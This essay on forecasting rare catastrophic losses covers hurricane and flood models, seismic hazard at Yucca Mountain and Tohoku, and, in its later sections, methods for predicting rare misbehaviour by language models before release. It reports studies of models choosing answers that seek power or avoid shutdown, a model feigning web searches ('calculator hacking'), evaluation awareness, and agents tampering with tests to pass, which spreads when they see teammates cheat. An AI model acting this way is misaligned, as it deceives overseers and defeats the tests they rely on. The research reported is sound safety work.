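Some of the worst surprises came from losses the models left out. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina's storm surge broke through the levees and flood walls around New Orleans, and about 80% of the city flooded. A model of wind damage could not have predicted that loss, however accurate its winds were. Afterwards, modellers paid more attention to flooding and demand surge, the rise in repair costs when a disaster creates a shortage of builders and materials.

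The Commission now requires hurricane models to include demand surge, but the losses it reviews under the hurricane standards exclude flood damage, including storm surge. It reviews flood models separately, under standards it first adopted in 2017. This separation makes sense where different policies cover wind and flood. But an insurer that covers both can't simply add the two 200-year losses. It has to know how often severe wind and flood damage occur in the same storm.

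The 2011 floods in Thailand submerged large industrial estates north of Bangkok and cost insurers more than $10 billion, but the major modelling companies had no model of Thai floods. Insurers that relied on those companies' models therefore had loss curves that left out Thai floods. No test of the models for other countries and hazards would have revealed this gap. Insurers could have found it only by comparing the places and hazards they covered with those they had modelled. Modellers have since built flood models for Thailand.

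### Machine learning inside catastrophe models

These models now use some machine learning. Verisk's *AI in catastrophe modeling* describes uses that include detailed risk reports on individual properties and faster loss estimates for portfolios with complicated insurance terms. Reinsurance News reports that Karen Clark's current company sees potential in using it to find the wind patterns behind major wildfires. Both are vendors' descriptions of their own products rather than evidence of accuracy.

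The risk of extrapolation depends on the task. Developers can check a network that approximates the insurance terms to save time against the full calculation for losses of any size, including the largest in the catalogue. They have no such reference when a network predicts damage from winds stronger than those in the claims data. *Beyond accuracy*, from Australia's Actuaries Institute, warns that a damage model could predict total losses well by learning which postcodes had many claims, without learning how vulnerable the buildings are. Such a model might fail when a storm hits a different area or brings stronger winds.

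Networks that generate the storms pose a similar problem. In an essay for the Society of Actuaries, Nguyen (2026) highlights the FourCastNet experiment, in which a weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast them. A storm-generating network could fail in the same way and produce an event catalogue with too few of the storms that determine the 200-year loss.

Florida's 2025 standards address AI directly for the first time. One new standard requires modellers to document where they use AI in developing and running the model, how they collected the data and trained the system, and how they measure its effectiveness. Another covers AI in software engineering, and requires rules on permitted uses, quality checks, named people responsible for oversight and immediate reporting of malfunctions. Neither sets a specific test for predictions outside the training range,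 though the Commission's other standards still apply to the whole model. A modeller could run such a test by training a damage model without the claims from Hurricane Michael, which struck Florida as a Category 5 storm in 2018, and checking whether it predicts them.

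## Earthquake hazard estimates tested with evidence older than the records

Florida's hurricane modellers have 125 years of landfall records, and they can compare their models' results for recent storms with insurers' claims. But a fault near a nuclear site may go 50,000 years between large earthquakes, and seismometers have existed only since the 1880s. Some natural features preserve evidence from part of the time before those records. A boulder balanced on a narrow base shows that the ground hasn't shaken hard enough to topple it since it settled there, and a layer of sand far inland can show where a tsunami once reached.

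### From faults to shaking

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which Allin Cornell introduced in 1968, estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed any given level. It has four steps:

1. List the faults and other sources that could shake the site.
2. Estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude, using recorded earthquakes, traces of old ruptures and the speed at which the two sides of a fault move past each other.
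3. For each magnitude and distance, estimate the probability that the shaking exceeds a level z. Similar earthquakes can shake a site very differently, so this step uses a whole distribution.
4. Multiply each earthquake's yearly rate by that probability and add up the results:

yearly rate of shaking above z = Σ (rate of earthquake i) × P(shaking above z, given earthquake i)

Experts rarely agree on a single value for each input to a hazard calculation, so analysts include the alternatives as weighted branches of a "logic tree". *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) describes the analysis for Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. The analysis used five possible speeds for the main fault, from 0.6 to 3.1 mm a year. For a magnitude 7 earthquake 5 km away, its models gave typical peak accelerations from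 0.27 to 0.50 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Each combination of branches produces a hazard curve, which plots yearly probability against shaking. The weighted average of these curves is the mean hazard curve.

Many hazard maps show the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. A nuclear plant that ran for 40 years would have an 8% chance of experiencing shaking stronger than this. For shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, a common level for critical facilities, the chance over the same 40 years is 0.4%. Buried nuclear waste stays dangerous for much longer, so analysts for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada extended the calculation to a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million, equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years.

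*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) explains that the calculation doesn't require 100 million years of history, even though the mountain is only about 10 million years old. If a large earthquake strikes a nearby fault once in 50,000 years, the 1-in-a-million level is the shaking that 1 in 20 such earthquakes would exceed, and the 1-in-100-million level is the shaking that 1 in 2,000 would exceed.

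### Impossible shaking at Yucca Mountain

The strongest 1 in 2,000 is hard to estimate. Analysts usually assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit. The table shows a made-up site where a large earthquake occurs every 50,000 years and produces a median acceleration of 0.3 g, for two possible standard deviations of the logarithm.

| Yearly probability | Share of earthquakes above the level | Standard deviation 0.6 | Standard deviation 0.8 |
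|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 | 0.8 g | 1.1 g |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 | 1.4 g | 2.4 g |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 2.2 g | 4.2 g |

If analysts can't decide between the two values, they weight them equally and average the resulting probabilities. At 4.2 g, the wider curve accounts for 99% of the average. For the rarest levels of shaking, a mean hazard curve can therefore depend almost entirely on the branches that give the highest probabilities.

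*Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (Stepp, Wong and colleagues, 2001) describes the Yucca Mountain analysis, which several dozen specialists finished in 1998 after three years of work. Its design levels for shaking had annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. When analysts later extended the mean curve to rarer shaking, it gave accelerations of 3 g at 1 in a million, 6 g at 1 in 10 million and 11 g at 1 in 100 million. The peak ground velocity at 1 in 100 million was 13 m/s. According to Hanks and colleagues, most qualified seismologists considered the highest values physically impossible. Underground nuclear tests nearby had produced 5 to 10 g at close range and shattered cliffs.

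In 2003, the US Department of Energy set up a committee to investigate. One option was to cut off the bell curve at two or three standard deviations, but the committee found no analysis that justified this. Recorded shaking followed the assumed curve to slightly beyond two standard deviations, which about 1 in 44 earthquakes exceed. The data did not confirm the curve at 1 in 2,000 or show where to cut it off.

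The committee instead looked for a limit set by the strength of rock. One of its researchers, D. J. Andrews, simulated an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the main fault. In the simulation, the ground slipped 15 metres at the surface, more than twice the largest slip known for any earthquake of that type. From this work, the committee estimated that ground velocity at the waste tunnels could not physically exceed 3.6 m/s if the rock can yield, or 5.8 m/s if it is perfectly elastic.

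The volcanic rock around the tunnels provided a separate check, because it contains cavities that gas left about 12 million years ago. Ground velocities above 1 to 2 m/s would probably have damaged the rock around the cavities, but the committee found no sign of even minor damage.

The committee concluded that the 1998 mean curve was also too high at ordinary design levels, mainly because the 1998 models predicted stronger typical shaking than newer models did. The branches with wide distributions added to the error at the rarest levels. The committee's report includes a bounded hazard curve for the tunnels, but by 2013 nobody had planned a new full analysis, and the repository's future looked bleak.

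### Rocks that have not fallen

Balanced rocks on the mountain's west face were part of the evidence against the 1998 curve at design levels. James Brune and colleagues recognised in the 1990s that such rocks could test hazard estimates. To use a rock this way, researchers must know how strong shaking would have to be to topple it and how long it has stood in its present position.

Suppose a rock has stood for 10,000 years and would fall at a certain level of shaking. If earthquakes strike independently at a constant rate, the rock's chance of surviving that long is exp(−10,000/T), where T is the model's return period, in years, for shaking strong enough to topple it.

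| Return period in the model | Chance that the rock is still standing |
|---|---|
| 2,000 years | 0.7% |
| 3,300 years | 5% |
| 5,000 years | 14% |
| 20,000 years | 61% |

A rock that is still standing is strong evidence against the first model but no evidence against the last. The 5% cut-off again comes from the rule of three, since 10,000 divided by 3 is about 3,300.

The acceleration needed to topple a rock depends on how long the shaking pushes it in one direction, so a long pulse can topple a rock that a brief jolt of the same acceleration would leave standing. Researchers therefore estimate a probability of toppling for each kind of shaking and combine it with the model's rates. For a stack of rocks at Yucca Mountain called Tripod, which Hanks and colleagues dated to 60,000–75,000 years, the rates in the 1998 mean curve would have to be cut by a factor of 22 to 27 to give the stack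 even a 5% chance of surviving. If Tripod and the other rocks had been fragile for only 15,000 years, the minimum age, they would no longer clearly contradict the curve.

Rood and colleagues improved the dating at Double Rock, a site near Diablo Canyon and about the same distance from the main fault. They studied seven balanced rocks on old sea stacks, which became fragile as the blocks around them fell away. Cosmic rays produce beryllium-10 in newly exposed rock, so its concentration shows how long ago a neighbouring block fell. The 31 samples gave ages from 17,000 to 95,000 years. The team took the youngest cluster, at about 21,000 years, as the time since the rocks reached their present shapes. Many earlier studies had assumed 10,000 years.

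The team then took the Diablo Canyon model, recalculated for Double Rock, and removed every branch that gave the most fragile rock less than a 5% chance of surviving 21,000 years. This excluded branches that predicted toppling more often than about once in 7,000 years. For shaking with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, the mean estimate of peak acceleration fell by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 g. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles narrowed by 49%, from 0.47–1.51 g to 0.44–0.97 g.

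The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because other plausible values for the rock's age and strength gave reductions from 8% to 51%. The team also reports that the rock is inconsistent with about 93% of the weighted hazard curves, assuming that the curves don't cross. That is hard to reconcile with an upper end of 0.97 g, because removing the highest 93% of such curves would leave an upper end near 0.5 g.

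Another weakness is that nobody can test the rocks that fell. If each of 50 fragile rocks at a site had an independent 5% chance of survival under a model, there would be a 92% chance that at least one still stood, so finding one would be weak evidence against the model. Rocks at the same site go through the same earthquakes, so their survival is far from independent. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the plant, helped pay for the study, according to Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks*, and three of the 11 researchers worked for the company.

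Later work applied the method to the San Andreas fault. Anna Rood and others dated balanced rocks at Lovejoy Buttes and concluded that the existing model overestimated the shaking from rare, large earthquakes on the part of the fault nearest Los Angeles, according to Global Earthquake Model's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*.

### Tsunami deposits and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake

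Standing rocks can show that an estimate is too high but not that it is too low, because a model that predicts far too little shaking also predicts that they will stand. A fallen rock could in principle reveal an underestimate, but erosion topples rocks too. Caves can provide better evidence. Hanks and colleagues cite a study of caves 40 km west of the Dead Sea fault, where fallen formations record 185,000 years of earthquakes. The formations' ages match those of disturbed layers in the Dead Sea's sediments, which ties most of the damage to large earthquakes on that fault.

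Tsunami deposits can show that a coast's hazard has been underestimated. In 869, the Jogan tsunami flooded the coast of Tohoku in north-eastern Japan, and geologists described its deposits in a 2001 paper. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the same coast sent a tsunami over sea walls 10 metres high. The disaster left more than 19,000 people dead or missing and crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant.

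The government had forecast a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake for that part of the coast within 30 years. The actual earthquake released about 150 times as much energy. The government had divided the Japan Trench, where one plate slides under another, into segments and assumed that they would not break together, but five of them did.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) explains why the older evidence had so little influence. Since 1980, many seismologists had believed that magnitude 9 earthquakes happen only where a young plate sinks quickly, which ruled out Tohoku. The available record seemed to confirm this, since it contained no magnitude 9 earthquakes there. But instruments have measured earthquakes of that size reliably only since about 1950, and a trench that produces one every 1,000 years has a 94% chance of producing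 none in 60 years.

The theory failed in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where it had predicted a maximum of about magnitude 8. By 2008, researchers had concluded that many, perhaps all, subduction zones could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. Satellite measurements also showed strain building up off Tohoku faster than the old view implied. But seismologists had long tended to play down geological evidence of giant earthquakes, and the 2010 hazard map did not reflect the new thinking. The map put the greatest danger further south, along the Nankai Trough.

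A better forecast could have changed how people responded to warnings. In Kamaishi, where a $1.6 billion breakwater collapsed, 935 people died. Many of them had time to leave but believed they were safe. A better forecast might not have led to higher walls, because walls that could stop a tsunami like the one in 2011 cost too much. The planned replacements are therefore about 12 metres high and meant for tsunamis that come every 200 to 300 years.

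### The dispute over hazard maps

Stein and colleagues argue that Tohoku was part of a pattern. The 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti also struck faults mapped as low hazard. Large earthquakes after the publication of a global hazard map in 1999 often produced stronger shaking than the map had predicted. They concede that this comparison is biased against the map because it includes only places where a large earthquake happened, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Their best argument is that governments adopted the maps without rigorous tests, even though the records were so short that mapmakers relied on their preconceptions to choose key values. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainties and to test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a uniform hazard across a region.

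Robert Geller, one of the three, had gone further in 2011 and concluded that the map and its methods should be discarded, because every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck a place with a relatively low mapped probability. Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied to him and to a 2011 article by Stein and colleagues. They objected mainly that the critics had confused where earthquakes occur with the probability of strong shaking at a given place.

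Suppose a map divides a country into 100 equal areas and is exactly right. In 10 of them, the chance of damaging shaking within 30 years is 26%, and in the other 90 it is 3%. On average, damaging shaking will occur in 2.6 of the high-hazard areas and 2.7 of the low-hazard ones over that period. Disasters in low-hazard areas are therefore compatible with a perfect map, but a long unbroken run of them would be unlikely. If disasters were independent, ten in a row would fall in low-hazard areas only about once in 850 cases. Deaths also depend on tsunamis, buildings and population, so they are a poor measure of whether a shaking map was right.

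Direct comparisons of shaking test the maps more fairly. The 2018 conference abstract *Testing PSHA Input Data, Source Models and Hazard Estimates* cites Miyazawa and Mori, who mapped the strongest shaking recorded across Japan over 500 years. Their map agreed with the shaking that Japan's 2008 hazard map gave for a 475-year return period. This supports the hazard map at that return period, but 500 years of records can't include the earthquake of 869, and they provide little evidence about shaking that occurs once in 10,000 years.

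Defenders of the method can fairly say that its formula did not fail at Tohoku, because it would have given a higher hazard if the analysts had included magnitude 9 earthquakes. The omission also supports the critics, because an earthquake missing from the list of sources adds nothing to the total, however many branches the logic tree has. The 2020 edition of Japan's maps allows for more variation in the source regions of large earthquakes along the Japan Trench, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Key points for the National Seismic Hazard Maps* (2020). Like the heat curves refitted after 2021, the revised maps must be tested against evidence other than the disaster that prompted the revision.

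## Predicting rare behaviour of language models from small tests

Tests of AI models are small compared with how much the models are used after release, much as earthquake records are short compared with the gaps between large earthquakes. A language model is a neural network that writes text in response to a prompt. Developers typically test one on hundreds or thousands of prompts for each kind of misbehaviour, then release it to perhaps more than a billion people.

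Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A test of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of revealing this, but a billion prompts a day would produce about 1,000 cases. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 prompts with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000, or a million cases a day.

### What testing can show about life-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades earlier in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

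Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

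Extrapolating from debugging doesn't help much. In one program, the chance of failure on a single input fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these rates. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target allows about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program to that level, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

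Language models are easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real events. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability is testable when a system receives few inputs and testers can run them quickly. If the system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But they add that testers must also judge whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

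Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and the person starts with no information about it, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. Anyone much more confident than this must be relying on other evidence.

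Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could close the gap. If all ten of a team's previous products were reliable enough, a similar calculation gives a 92% chance that the next will be too, provided it resembles the others. Several teams can write separate versions of a program and use the majority output, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a design has some property, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Combining these sources increases confidence, but not by several orders of magnitude.

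They recommended keeping designs simple, using separate safety systems and, above all, not requiring any piece of software to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time followed this approach, with 1 in 10,000 per demand as the lowest failure probability assumed for safety-critical software.

### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how likely each test prompt was to get a harmful answer, rather than only whether it got one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They called this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It can show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer even when a test produces none.

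The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, and measure the probability p of the unwanted output for each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About 1 prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest of them and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
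4. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability. The result is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

According to extreme value theory, the line is straight if the scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues assumed such a tail, which amounts to setting the shape parameter to zero instead of estimating it.

A made-up example shows how the forecast grows. For simplicity, the line goes through only two measured points.

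| Share of prompts that reach this level | Probability of the unwanted output | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest values. If the second measurement were three times lower or three times higher, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would be 0.3% or 6%, respectively.

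To test the method on misuse, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and ran them on four models from Anthropic. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful text without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 500,000 prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so typical prompts determined the forecast for the extreme ones. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

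| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value fit | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The extreme-value fit underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%.

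The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which the misaligned answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model or important data elsewhere. They varied the background instructions that a company might give the model and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written answers may differ from what it does in open-ended tasks.

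They suggest that the same line could extend to billions of prompts, with only "slightly more extrapolation". The longest extrapolation they checked covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the distance extrapolated. Overestimating a risk is usually safer than underestimating it, but the growing error suggests that the true tail bends away from the line.

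### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

The forecast needs a probability for each prompt, and measuring it for complete answers can take thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer across 10,000 random samples.

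| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the answers, and its errors matter when the behaviour is this rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. To measure a rare behaviour by counting, researchers need a judge whose false alarms are rarer than the behaviour itself.

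Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, was an early attempt. The usual remedy for rare failures is to find a prompt that causes one and train the model on it, but this does nothing about failures that nobody finds. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the total probability of the inputs that cause a failure, without necessarily finding one. They studied a simple version of the problem, in which inputs come from a known distribution and the task is to estimate how often the model ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

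The paper compares two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that come closer to triggering the target token, then corrects the estimate for favouring them. Activation extrapolation uses the numbers inside the network. One version splits each input's numbers into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then pairs each part with the remainders from other inputs as well as its own. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if none of the inputs did.

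Importance sampling generally did better, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. The recombination method treats the two parts as independent, which they often aren't, and its estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high.

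Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. At each step, their algorithm keeps the internal states closest to the target, copies them and varies the copies, much as the rare-event method for heatwaves copied promising simulations. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

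When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is more biased. The new method is also biased, since it varies the internal states according to a fitted distribution that may not match the real one.

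Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers from larger models. They changed a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sampled from that version, and corrected the result:

estimated probability = average of [ harmful × P(answer, original) / P(answer, unsafe) ]

Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The estimate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, we would expect about 100 harmful answers from the unsafe version and 0.05 from the original.

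Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, so the comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. The method also depends on the unsafe version misbehaving in the same ways as the original. If the original has a failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

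They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model will respond to the many wordings users choose. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value theory to extrapolate from measured requests to unseen ones.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) extrapolate directly from the unsafe version of the model. They blend its word probabilities with those of the original model in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. In their data, the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises. For example, if compliance is 10% when that share is 60%, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line to 100% gives a rate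 of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on one small model, using requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which requests would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts, and the method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. The score depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are right. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that nothing guarantees the straight line continues, whereas importance sampling is mathematically guaranteed to be correct on average.

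### Replaying real conversations before release

All of these experiments used artificial prompts or requests chosen for being harmful. To predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, developers need prompts that resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release the team grades real conversations the same way.

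The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
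| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The team also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

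The method did less well against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it did better than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely moved, and the no-change forecast was hard to beat in those categories. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays gave the closer estimate in 8.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. When they compared replays of old and new conversations in the same software, no category's rate differed by more than a factor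 of about 2.5.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the software and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison. The advantage over the difficult prompts was not statistically significant on the first set (p = 0.13) and only just significant on the corrected second set (p = 0.047).

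The replays can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. A retrospective check showed that an automated search of the replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. A search of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur more than 28,000 times daily.

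Realistic prompts can also make tests harder for a model to recognise. This matters because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

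Replaying the work of AI agents is harder, because an agent's next step depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed. The team had a second language model imitate the responses of these tools, using the original transcript, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. When a third model was shown a real transcript and an imitation, it identified the real one only about half the time. The team had tuned the imitation against this kind of judge, so a better judge might still tell the two apart.

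Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 64% of cases the replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Old public conversations therefore give a rough but usable forecast for chatbots.

The check after release can miss the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If it overlooks a subtle form of deception, both figures will be too low and may still agree. For some categories the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

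### More prompts of the same kind

A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which would help if developers know which conversations are risky. In a summary of the method, OpenAI still recommends traditional tests for severe but rare risks.

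An extreme-value fit can predict behaviour over more prompts than were tested, but only if the worst prompts belong to the same tail as the ones in the sample. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. Without one, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them might give 6.5% for the worst of a million, as in the made-up example. But there is a 63% chance that those million prompts include at least one that always causes misbehaviour. Flood predictions have the same problem when the record lacks the most dangerous type of storm.

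Some situations don't occur in present use. A company might give a model control of its payments for the first time, or set it to work with hundreds of other agents. No sample of past conversations, however large, includes the model's behaviour in those situations. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden changes in a model's abilities. Applying either forecast to a new kind of situation would require separate evidence that the model behaves there as it does in familiar ones.

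## AI agents tested alone and AI agents working in large groups

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. Developers mostly test them one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in groups whose members read and build on one another's work. Even a large number of single-agent tests includes no examples of agents working this way.

### Cheating after a teammate has cheated

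Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. At least four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, which means fixing each design and analysis in writing before starting.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

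Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a record of the code their teammates had just submitted, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

This contrast doesn't prove that seeing the cheat caused the difference. The cheats came from real teammates, so a problem that tempts agents to cheat would produce both a cheat in the record and more cheating in the next round. The causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record. Copies of the same model received the same problems and instructions, and only one feature of the record varied. The experiment below varied the number of accepted cheats, with 78 agents in each condition.

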